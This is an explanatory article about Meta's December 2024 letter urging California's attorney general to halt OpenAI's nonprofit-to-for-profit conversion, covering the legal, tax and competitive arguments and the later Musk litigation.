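# Meta's December 2024 letter asking California to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion

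## OpenAI's conversion plan and what Meta asked California to do

On 12 December 2024 Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter to stop its competitor OpenAI from restructuring. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and under the new plan it would give up control of the business in exchange for a stake in it. Lawyers and reporters called this plan the conversion. Meta made five requests, ranging from a review of the deal to a halt in all of OpenAI's for-profit activity. OpenAI never carried out the conversion in that form. In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed a different transaction, the recapitalization.

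### A charity with a company underneath it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI, Inc., a research laboratory, as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. It registered in California as an out-of-state nonprofit and had its principal place of business there, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the founding documents, which limited OpenAI to charitable or educational ends, ruled out "the private gain of any person", and committed it to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". That qualifier gave OpenAI much more latitude on open source than it had on private gain.

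Donors funded OpenAI's early work, when it had no products or revenue. In a 27 December 2024 post about its structure, OpenAI (2024) said it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, as well as computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees could take profits from it up to a cap, which for some investors was 100 times their money, and any profits beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps were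 both valuable. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to fire Altman, the chief executive. After most employees threatened to quit, he got the job back. The nonprofit kept its legal power over the company, but the episode probably reassured few investors.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

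OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024), the investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares once certain conditions are met. These notes required the nonprofit's board to give up control of the for-profit and OpenAI to remove the cap on returns. If OpenAI did not complete this conversion within two years, the investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation. OpenAI was on course for $3.6 billion of revenue and more than $5 billion of losses in 2024, so the sum at risk was larger than a year's losses.

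In the December post, OpenAI said it planned to convert because large investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It would turn the for-profit subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would issue ordinary stock. The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would then hire its own staff to run charitable programs in fields such as health care, education and science.

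OpenAI wrote in this post that the corporation "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business", which leaves the nonprofit little to control. The Markup read the post more generously, noting that it stopped short of saying that control would move to the for-profit. Reuters had reported in September that the nonprofit would lose control of the core business, and The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024) described its future holding as a minority stake. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* gave the stake's reported value as about $37.5 billion, or roughly 24 percent of the October valuation. The central question for any regulator was whether that was a fair price for control and for the profits above the caps.

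### Why California had a say

A charity has no shareholders to object when its directors sell something for too little, so state attorneys general do that for the public. They enforce the charitable trust, the legal duty to use assets given or held for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. Delaware had authority over OpenAI because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California had authority because OpenAI operated there. In *American Center for Education v. Cavnar* (1978), a California court held that a charity with its people, assets and most of its activity in the state could not escape California law merely by incorporating elsewhere.

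Bonta's office was already looking into the conversion when Meta wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) reported that OpenAI was in early talks with the office by the start of November, and that people familiar with the talks expected regulators to examine how OpenAI valued its intellectual property. On 6 December, six days before Meta's letter, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI, citing clauses in its articles of incorporation under which its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". He asked what the restructuring plan was, how OpenAI planned to transfer assets and what the assets were worth, and he wanted answers by 8 January. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) made these questions public only in late January, so Meta may not have known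 of them.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in 2024 and then, on 5 August, in federal court, where he claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken about $45 million in donations from him on the promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. On 14 November he amended the complaint, adding xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. He also added Bonta, the California attorney general, to whom Meta would write in December. Musk's lawyers wanted Bonta on their side but listed him as a defendant because he had not responded.

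On 29 November the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct until the case is decided. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, wanted the judge to bar four things:

- agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors;
- shared directors between OpenAI and Microsoft, and any use of sensitive information gained through them;
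- steps toward converting the nonprofit, or transfers of its material assets;
- business between the nonprofit and any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

They called the order against the conversion "narrow" and argued that undoing the deal later would be far harder than delaying it. They also relied on the regulators. A later filing by OpenAI (2026) quotes Musk's argument that the company had "not received, and may never obtain, proper approvals" from California and Delaware. Two weeks after the motion, Meta asked Bonta to intervene, which would have helped Musk a great deal.

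### The letter

The Wall Street Journal reported the letter on Friday 13 December, a day after it was dated. OpenAI filed its opposition to Musk's motion the same day. The Verge then published the letter's full text, which was signed "Meta Platforms" with no executive's name. OpenAI did not publish its own account of the plan until two weeks later. When Meta objected to the plan, outsiders knew about it mainly from press reports, and OpenAI had not settled its terms.

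Meta's main argument was that approval would encourage other startups to begin as charities and turn commercial once profits were in sight. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake. Meta also accused OpenAI of "taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity" for private gain, as quoted in Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too*.

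Most headlines summarized Meta's requests with a single verb. Engadget used "stop", as did Jaiswal's Reuters report, *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit*, which then used "block" in its first sentence. Meta did want the conversion stopped, but Bonta could have granted some of its requests in full and still allowed the conversion, while the request for a pause went well beyond blocking it.

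### What the five requests would have meant

Meta's mildest request was that Bonta review the transaction, including the timing of asset transfers. Timing mattered because the value of OpenAI's assets changed so quickly. Investors' valuation of the company rose elevenfold, from $14 billion in 2021 to $157 billion in October 2024. A price for the nonprofit's software or patents that was fair in 2021 would look far too low by the end of 2024, and directors who knew that a conversion was coming would have had a reason to move assets early. A review would have meant demanding contracts, valuations and the date of each transfer. Lamerdin had asked OpenAI about much of this the week before, so Meta was requesting something Bonta's office was already willing to do.

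Meta also made the harder request that Bonta examine whether earlier transfers had depleted the nonprofit by moving staff, technology or other assets to the for-profit side for less than they were worth. Musk and Zilis made the same charge more strongly, alleging that Altman and Microsoft had "siphoned" people and intellectual property out of the charity. Such an inquiry would have had to go back at least to 2019. Abandoning the conversion would have made a review of the new deal pointless, but OpenAI would still have had to answer for the transfers it had already made. If the nonprofit had received too little for them, the natural remedy would have been compensation.

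Taken literally, Meta's request to pause all of OpenAI's for-profit activities covered almost everything the organization did. OpenAI complained that its structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much more than control the for-profit, so the for-profit handled the research, products and sales. More than 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week, most of them without paying, and a pause would have affected them too. It would also have cut off the revenue of a business that was already losing billions of dollars a year, and probably its access to new money.

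Musk, who was suing the company, had asked for less than Meta. His motion would have frozen the conversion and the transfer of assets. He and Zilis also wanted its ban on self-dealing to stop the for-profit entities from accepting further funding, but the motion included no request to switch off existing products. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the order would "debilitate OpenAI's business" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If that was true of Musk's order, the pause Meta wanted would have come close to shutting the company down.

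By 2024 the nonprofit's main asset was its interest in the for-profit, so pausing the business for any length of time would also have destroyed much of the value that Bonta had a duty to protect. The nonprofit would have shared the loss with Microsoft and the other investors. An attorney general would probably ask for such a pause only as a last resort. Meta may have meant something narrower, such as a stop to new commercial deals during the review, but it did not ask for that.

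Meta also urged Bonta to take direct action but didn't specify what kind. He could have sued OpenAI, joined Musk's case, or refused to accept the deal until its terms improved. California had a precedent for holding out for better terms. After Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been citing that case in letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware since Altman's firing. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, wanted OpenAI to lose its nonprofit status and pay a wholly separate charity for control, at least $30 billion by his estimate. He would have let OpenAI become an ordinary company at the right price, while Meta wanted the state to prevent it from becoming one.

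Meta's last request was that Bonta regard Musk and Zilis as fit to represent the interests of Californians in the dispute. (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wrote to Musk about the letter, in messages that became public in 2026.) The endorsement had no legal force, but it was relevant to a weakness in their case, their standing, or legal right to bring a particular claim to court. California's law on self-dealing in charities allows suits by the attorney general, the charity itself, and its members, directors and officers. Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI years before. Their only other option was to become relators, private people whom Bonta, as attorney general, could authorize to sue on the public's behalf. They asked him for that status, but he had still not answered when Gonzalez Rogers ruled on their motion in March 2025.

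## The argument that startups would use charities to get started

Meta's prediction that other startups would begin as charities rested on the tax deduction for gifts, which would make taxpayers carry part of the cost. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Founders set up a nonprofit and raise donations for research, which the donors deduct from their taxable income.
2. Once the technology is good enough to sell, the founders move it into a for-profit company.
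3. The early backers earn what ordinary investors earn, and they keep their tax deductions as well.
4. Rival startups, which have no such help, must copy the method or fall behind.

Musk had made the argument before Meta did. The Tribune quoted a March 2023 tweet in which he asked, "If this is legal, why doesn’t everyone do it?" *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened his state lawsuit in February 2024, makes the argument in two paragraphs, and Meta reused parts of them almost word for word. Both texts contain the phrase "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", and both describe a nonprofit's backers getting the same upside as people who "invest the conventional way". Musk's lawyers put "invests" in quotation marks when they meant donating. In the passage Jaiswal reported, Meta wrote of "non-profit investors" without those inner quotation marks, and so lost the distinction between OpenAI's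 donors and its investors, on which much of the argument depends.

### What OpenAI's founders promised

Meta based its legal argument on the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware in December 2015. California's charity registry has a copy, filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate makes OpenAI a charity under section 501(c)(3), the part of US tax law that exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. It describes the organization's property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and bars any of its income or assets from going to directors, officers or other private persons. Lawyers call such a transfer to insiders private inurement. The nonprofit has no stock, so its founders never had shares in it to sell.

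Meta quoted the certificate accurately but left parts out. Its ellipses removed the sentence on open-sourcing the technology, and the quotation stopped before the dissolution clause. Under that clause, if OpenAI closes, whatever it has left after paying its debts must go to another tax-exempt organization or to a government for a public purpose. Neither omission misleads the reader. The dissolution clause would have helped Meta's case, since it rules out a payout to the founders even when the charity closes.

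The certificate supports Meta's argument less than Meta wanted, though, because it also allows OpenAI any lawful activity open to a Delaware nonprofit, and nonprofits may own companies. A charity can sell a building or a patent if it gets a fair price and spends the money on its purpose, so the promise to keep assets in charity only rules out giving them away, not exchanging them for fair value. (The judges in Musk's case took up the separate question of whether his gifts had created an enforceable charitable trust.) A legal scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly said that Musk's fraud theory is hard to sustain unless OpenAI explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary.

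There is little sign that OpenAI's founders intended a conversion from the start. When they applied for tax exemption in 2016, they told the tax authority that they planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and no role in developing commercial products, according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In November 2017, after he and Altman had met Musk and assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren’t honest with him in the end" about wanting a for-profit. That reflects badly on Brockman, but it shows that the founders' plans changed two years in. Anyone who deliberately copied OpenAI would have to give the tax authority the same answers knowing they were false.

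### Who put in the money

OpenAI received most of its roughly $137 million in donations before the for-profit subsidiary existed, according to tax filings described by TechStory, and in 2021 the nonprofit took in only $3,066. Its major donors received no shares for their gifts. They included the foundations of Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, Amazon Web Services, and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, according to the trial log *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

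Investors had committed at least $17.7 billion to the for-profit side by October 2024, including a further $10 billion from Microsoft after its first $1 billion. Donations came to less than 1 percent of that sum. In return, the investors got claims on future profits. They got no charitable deduction, even though OpenAI had advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Musk's lawyers estimated that a donor saves about 50 cents in tax for every dollar given. If every OpenAI donor had saved that much, the public would have contributed about $69 million over several years. OpenAI raised almost a hundred times that amount in October 2024 alone. A subsidy of this size seems unlikely to force every other AI company to start as a charity.

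Early money matters more than its size suggests. *What's going on here this is a bait and switch* (2026) reports a 2022 message, shown at the 2026 trial, in which Musk complained to Altman that he had "provided almost all the seed, A and B round funding". An ordinary startup would have given shares in return for that money, but OpenAI gave none, which left more for everyone who got a stake later. If starting as a charity makes anyone rich, it is probably the staff and the later investors. Meta named the donors as the ones who would benefit, though they were the only group to put in money and get nothing back.

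The groups overlapped a little. Altman answered Musk's complaint by recalling that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company. Musk turned it down, according to OpenAI's account in Sherwood News. If he had accepted, he would have come close to being the "non-profit investor" Meta had in mind, depending on what he paid for the shares. Altman lent the nonprofit $3.75 million and later forgave the loan. He has no direct stake in OpenAI but testified to an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

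### What a backer would earn on $1 million

Suppose a wealthy Californian puts $1 million into AI research, and the resulting business grows tenfold. The table uses Musk's 50 percent figure for the deduction and a 37 percent tax on gains, roughly the top combined federal and state rate. It also assumes that the backer in the hybrid owes tax on the whole sale price because they have already deducted the cost.

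| Use of the $1 million | Net cost after deduction | Sale value of stake | Kept after tax | Kept per dollar of net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a charity | $500,000 | none | none | $0 |
| Investment in a company | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $6,670,000 | $6.67 |
| The hybrid Meta feared | $500,000 | $10,000,000 | $6,300,000 | $12.60 |

The hybrid returns almost twice as much as the investment for each dollar at risk. Musk's lawyers compared it to a basketball game in which the other team's baskets count double, and on these assumptions they were about right. Their 50 percent figure is also fair for a Californian in the top brackets, who pays 37 percent to the federal government and up to 13.3 percent to the state. In Texas, where Musk has lived since 2019, the deduction would save only federal tax.

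Nobody can lawfully get the hybrid's return by the route Meta described. US tax law lets donors deduct only the part of a gift that exceeds the value of what they receive for it, so a backer who pays $1 million for $1 million of shares can deduct nothing. If the backer donates the money first, they have no claim to shares later, and courts rarely help. Fortune (2024) described attempts to recover tax-deductible donations, or to redirect them afterwards, as "typically doomed".

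Musk, the donor Meta had recommended as a representative of the public, later sought the kind of return that Meta had warned about. The Decoder reported that before the 2026 trial, his lawyers sought between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that his $38 million of seed funding entitled him to a matching share of a company worth $500 billion. Even the lower figure is more than 2,000 times what he gave.

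### When the method would pay

The argument is stronger if it focuses on the price the charity gets for its technology rather than on the donors. Suppose $1 million of donations has produced software worth $10 million. If the new company pays the charity $10 million in cash or shares, the whole gain stays in charity, including the part taxpayers funded. If it pays $2 million, the company's owners keep the other $8 million. A founder would have good reason to copy the method if charities regularly sold their work for too little, but little reason otherwise.

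OpenAI's nonprofit was at real risk of accepting a low price because many people stood to gain from one. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in late 2024 that the nonprofit's original employees had moved to the for-profit side and now had a financial interest in it. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and ran the company. Chan Loui thought he could present his case to the board but could not take part in its deliberations or vote. The nonprofit had about $19 million in assets in 2022, which gave it little to bargain with against a company that investors valued at $157 billion.

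OpenAI defends the price of its first big transfer. In 2019 the nonprofit moved assets into the capped-profit company in return for a capped stake, on top of its right to profits above everyone's caps. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), an independent valuation supported the exchange. The response gives no figure, so outsiders can't check it. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023) found from tax filings that the nonprofit had kept all its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars, and had spent none of them on setting up the business. That is reassuring about the cash, but the filings don't establish the worth of the researchers and their software, which are the valuable things in an AI laboratory.

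A startup that copied OpenAI might gain little from tax-free growth, because a young company that spends more than it earns owes little or no income tax. For this reason, Chan Loui doubted that the tax authority had lost much on OpenAI, although outsiders can't see the for-profit's tax returns. The charity's reputation probably helped more. Wiblin argued that many leading scientists joined because OpenAI was a nonprofit and would have refused to work for an ordinary company. A second startup making the same promise would find it harder to persuade recruits who have seen what happened at OpenAI.

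The law also makes it harder for other startups to copy OpenAI. One obstacle is the charitable trust, which the San Francisco Foundation and its allies traced to *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) when they petitioned Bonta in 2025. Another is the ban on private inurement, which keeps founders from simply taking a charity's assets for themselves, though a charity may still pay its people well. OpenAI argued that employees' stakes in the business were a legitimate way to attract talent, and it compared itself to Mozilla, the nonprofit whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. Axios' *Musk vs. OpenAI* (2024) pointed out that universities and hospitals have long produced companies too. Well before OpenAI, Silicon Valley was familiar with commercial products that began as research funded by tax-deductible gifts.

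### How Blue Cross of California paid

The conversion of Blue Cross of California shows both the danger and the remedy. The insurer moved business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to investors. At first it gave charity nothing for the business it had moved. State regulators then insisted that the value of that business go to charity, and in 1996 it went to two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and The California Endowment.

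WellPoint's shares traded on the stock market, so regulators could look up what the business was worth. OpenAI had no public share price, and its $157 billion valuation came from private investors who had made their funding conditional on the end of nonprofit control. Chan Loui's colleague Jill Horwitz, an expert on health conversions, has cautioned that even in some of those, the resulting foundations should have received much more than they did.

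OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison in May 2025. The health cases, they argued, rested on statutes that apply only to health facilities, and OpenAI was not converting its nonprofit at all. By then the company had dropped its plan to take control away from the nonprofit. The answer fits the new plan much better than the one Meta had attacked. (The former head of The California Endowment, Robert Ross, was by this time advising OpenAI on its charitable work.)

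### Taylor's answer and the price of control

Bret Taylor replied to Meta that the nonprofit would continue and would receive full value for its stake. His reply addresses a weakness in the startup argument, since founders gain nothing by starting as a charity if the charity gets full value. He did not explain what full value meant for an organization that was giving up control as well as a claim on profits.

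Buyers of ordinary companies commonly pay a premium of 20 to 40 percent for control. Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's own lawyers agreed the nonprofit was due such a premium. That would raise the value of its reported $37.5 billion stake to between $45 billion and $52.5 billion. She had heard estimates as high as $80 billion, about half of the company's valuation.

The nonprofit's claim on profits was even harder to price. With a cap of 100 times its investment, Microsoft alone could collect $1 trillion on $10 billion before reaching it. The nonprofit's share could still be valuable, given how large OpenAI expected to become. In Wiblin's example, a 1 percent chance of $100 trillion is worth $1 trillion on average. The new investors evidently thought the caps might matter, since they wanted them removed.

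In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, 2.6 times the reported $37.5 billion stake. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer (Bloomberg, 2025), and the company's lawyers later called it a sham. The bid is poor evidence of a fair price because Musk is a competitor who was suing OpenAI, but it would have made the $37.5 billion figure awkward to defend.

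Some critics thought no amount of money could compensate OpenAI's nonprofit for losing control of the company. The nonprofit exists to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and they thought it could do more toward that by running a leading laboratory than by making grants from outside. Chan Loui told Wiblin that the nonprofit was in "a position that is rare." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* went further and argued that removing nonprofit control would violate the board's duty to the people the charity is meant to benefit.

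The argument for selling control was that if investors refused to fund a business under nonprofit control, competitors would overtake it, and the nonprofit would be in charge of a laboratory that no longer mattered. Chan Loui took this seriously. Wiblin wondered whether other investors might accept the old terms, and the 2025 recapitalization supported his doubts, since it left the nonprofit in control with shares worth about $130 billion. The loss of control was a stronger objection to the conversion than Meta's argument about startups, because it didn't depend on what other founders might do.

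### No known imitators

No startup is publicly known to have copied the method since 2024. Musk launched xAI as a for-profit company in the same year that he asked why everyone didn't use the method. But two years is a short time to judge by, because OpenAI announced its conversion plan almost nine years after its founding. A company that set out to imitate OpenAI in December 2024 could still be collecting donations today.

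Anyone considering it would also have to plan for regulators. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the two attorneys general, and a nonprofit was still in charge afterward. A founder who wants ordinary shares and a public mission can have both from the start by setting up a public benefit corporation and raising money from investors.

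## Meta's motives, its contact with Musk, and how others reacted

Meta stood to gain from delaying OpenAI's conversion whether or not its prediction about startups was right. OpenAI's investors had given it until October 2026 to convert, and a long review by Bonta would have used up some of that time even if he eventually approved the deal.

### What Meta said and what it stood to gain

Meta objected to the tax breaks for OpenAI's backers and the private use of charitable assets on grounds of fairness and law in its letter to Bonta. Meta's main cause in AI was openness. It let people download its Llama models and urged other companies to release theirs, although the Llama license required the very largest companies to ask permission first. Yet when Meta quoted OpenAI's founding certificate, it left out the commitment to open-sourcing. Perhaps its lawyers thought the words "when applicable"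 made the commitment too weak to be useful.

Meta was also one of OpenAI's biggest competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms joins forces with Elon Musk* (2024) pointed out that Meta had spent billions of dollars on models such as Llama 3, which competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had close ties to two of Meta's other rivals. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Apple had built OpenAI's models into its AI features.

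Zuckerberg wanted Meta AI, which is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to become the world's most used AI assistant by the end of 2024. In December, Meta said it had almost 600 million monthly users. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, so it is hard to say which was ahead. Meta AI's users came across it in apps they already had open, while ChatGPT's users sought it out, so Meta had reason to worry about any lead it had.

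The two companies also paid for their models differently. Meta's advertising business could cover its capital spending, which it expected to be $38 billion to $40 billion in 2024, mostly for servers and data centers. OpenAI depended on outside investors, so Meta benefited from anything that made them nervous.

The ordinary shares OpenAI planned to issue would also have helped it hire. Meta could pay researchers in stock they could sell on the open market, whereas OpenAI's employees held claims on capped profits, which were harder to value and sell. Competition for staff became much fiercer after the letter. Altman said in 2025 that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to lure people from OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025). Notebookcheck, drawing on court records and press reports, described a push at Meta to surpass GPT-4, followed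 by frustration when its models lagged.

No internal document explaining why Meta wrote to Bonta has come to light, so its motive can only be inferred from its position. The inference is fairly safe, because Meta had good commercial reasons to send the letter whether or not it also believed what it wrote.

When Meta sent its complaint to Bonta, he was already suing the company. He and other attorneys general had sued in 2023 over harm to young users of Instagram and Facebook. On 25 August 2026 he announced a proposed $17 billion settlement, which still needed a court's approval, in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Nothing suggests the case affected how Bonta handled the letter. But Meta can't have expected much goodwill from his office, and it was urging him to be strict with a competitor while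 fighting his lawsuit.

### Zuckerberg's text about the letter

On 13 December 2024, the day The Wall Street Journal reported the letter, Zuckerberg texted Musk that Meta had written to Bonta "supporting your lawsuit against OpenAI". He added that "someone (not us)" had leaked the letter, that it would be public within the hour, and that he wanted Musk to hear about it from him. Musk answered "Ok", and Zuckerberg then wrote that he had an idea, which he did not specify, to discuss by phone in the next few days. Internal Tech Emails' *Mark Zuckerberg texts Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the messages, which became public in March 2026 through Musk's lawsuit.

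Zuckerberg told Musk that no one at Meta had leaked the letter, but some coverage of the trial misreported this. SFist, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, wrote that he had told Musk someone at Meta leaked it. His denial doesn't prove much, since Meta had reasons to want the letter in the news, but no public evidence contradicts it.

Musk probably did not know about the letter until he got this text. If his lawyers had helped to write it, Zuckerberg would have had little reason to tell him about it a day after Meta sent it, or to explain whose side Meta had taken. Lawyers for the two companies could still have talked without telling either man. The phrases that the letter shares with Musk's first complaint are not evidence of contact, because that complaint had been public for nine months. Anyone who followed the federal case could also have seen that Musk and Zilis might have trouble with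 standing, and that an endorsement would help them.

Zuckerberg's description of the letter reveals more about motive. Meta had asked Bonta to protect charitable assets and fair competition, but Zuckerberg described the letter to Musk as help with a lawsuit. He naturally stressed how it would help Musk because he was writing to him, but he clearly expected Musk to welcome it.

### The $97.4 billion bid

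The two men were in touch again on 3 February 2025, when Zuckerberg praised the progress of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Musk was cutting federal jobs and contracts for President Trump. Zuckerberg said Meta's teams were ready to take down posts that threatened Musk's staff or exposed their private details, and he offered to help in other ways. Musk reacted with a heart and asked whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", meaning its intellectual property. Zuckerberg suggested they talk live, and Musk said he would call in the morning.

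If they spoke by phone, what they said is not public. A week later, on 10 February, Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Neither Meta nor Zuckerberg signed the letter of intent. Musk promised to withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted its conversion, according to *OpenAI presses for investigation of Musk 'anti-competitive behavior' ahead of trial*, an article in The Hill copied on QOSHE. That condition gave the bid much the same purpose as his lawsuit.

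Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out aren't public either. Meta was two months away from an antitrust trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which made it a bad time to buy into another competitor. Joining would also have been somewhat inconsistent with the letter, because the purchase, though not necessarily illegal, would have moved assets "built as a charity" to private investors, including Meta. Still, Zuckerberg was willing to hear the proposal.

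### OpenAI's search for evidence of coordination

OpenAI suspected that Meta and Musk were working together and tried to get Meta's documents. It subpoenaed Meta on 18 June 2025, and Meta objected on 2 July. Four discussions failed to settle the matter, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI*. On 21 August OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over its communications about any bid for OpenAI or any restructuring of the company, as Meenaktshi and Kalia reported for Reuters. The request about restructuring would presumably have covered drafts of the December 2024 letter and emails about it.

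Meta replied that its documents "can hold no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk" because it had not joined his bid. That does not follow, because a company can decline to join a bid and still share legal arguments with the bidder or plan a letter with him. Meta's stronger argument was that OpenAI should get documents about the bid from Musk, who was already a party to the case. Meta also called its own communications about OpenAI's restructuring irrelevant.

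Musk's lawyers also opposed the request, saying that OpenAI already had the bid documents from Musk and xAI, according to NDTV's *Musk's lawyers ask US judge to block OpenAI*. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that by the end of August a magistrate judge had postponed discovery about the bid and any role Meta had in it. Nobody outside Meta can rule out joint drafting without the company's internal documents, but there is very little public evidence for it, and the text of the December letter counts against it.

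### OpenAI's own letter to Bonta

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked Bonta to act against a competitor, as Meta had done in 2024. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, urging them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) quotes Kwon's complaint that Musk had repeatedly tried "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain".

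Kwon also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding, according to Russell's Sacramento Bee article about the letter, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the newspaper that two of the richest and most powerful people in the world were coordinating to undermine OpenAI. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter.

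OpenAI had better evidence against Musk than against Zuckerberg. Kwon cited a New Yorker article, published that day, about Musk's intermediaries who had circulated research on Altman's private life. The passage that Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating 'Attacks'* reprinted does not mention Meta. The texts between Musk and Zuckerberg, which had come out ten days earlier, show that the two discussed OpenAI and that Zuckerberg was glad to help Musk, but they contain nothing about investigating Altman.

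News reports quoted only parts of Kwon's letter, and none of those parts mentions Meta's December 2024 letter. OpenAI had an obvious reason to cite it, since Meta had endorsed Musk in it by name. But Kwon's letter praised the agreements OpenAI had later reached with Bonta, and citing Meta's letter would have reminded him of the objections to a plan OpenAI had since abandoned.

### How OpenAI used the texts at trial

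Musk's lawyers tried to keep his exchanges with Zuckerberg out of the trial. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* that they called the exchanges "tangential and prejudicial" and accused OpenAI of trying to turn the jury against Musk by linking him with Zuckerberg. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg offered to 'help' Elon Musk with DOGE in 2025*, they also wrote that some of the messages were about "this lawsuit", which made it harder to argue that the messages were irrelevant.

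Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave OpenAI wide latitude to explore Musk's motives. At a hearing in March 2026, she said he wanted billions of dollars to use "to compete with OpenAI", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). She then wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March, that his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue", and she refused to exclude the exhibits about xAI and the bid. She also allowed questions about his politics, to the extent that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors.

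OpenAI's lawyers brought up the December 2024 text on 30 April, while cross-examining Musk. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, also got Musk to confirm that he and several for-profit investors had tried to buy OpenAI's assets. Piedmont Exedra interpreted this as implying that Musk would have run them for profit. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge paused the trial that day after Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document, which opened the door to far more evidence about the bid.

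OpenAI used all this to portray Musk as a competitor with a grievance, which did not require proving that he had plotted with Meta. The jury sided with OpenAI in May without needing to decide whether he had.

### Reactions to Meta's letter

In December 2024, much of the press treated the letter as part of a fight among billionaires. GigaLaw's *Meta Asks California to Block OpenAI's Conversion to For-Profit Company* (2024) described Meta as "siding with Elon Musk" in a battle among the most powerful AI companies. SiliconANGLE called the alliance unlikely because Musk and Zuckerberg had once agreed to a cage fight.

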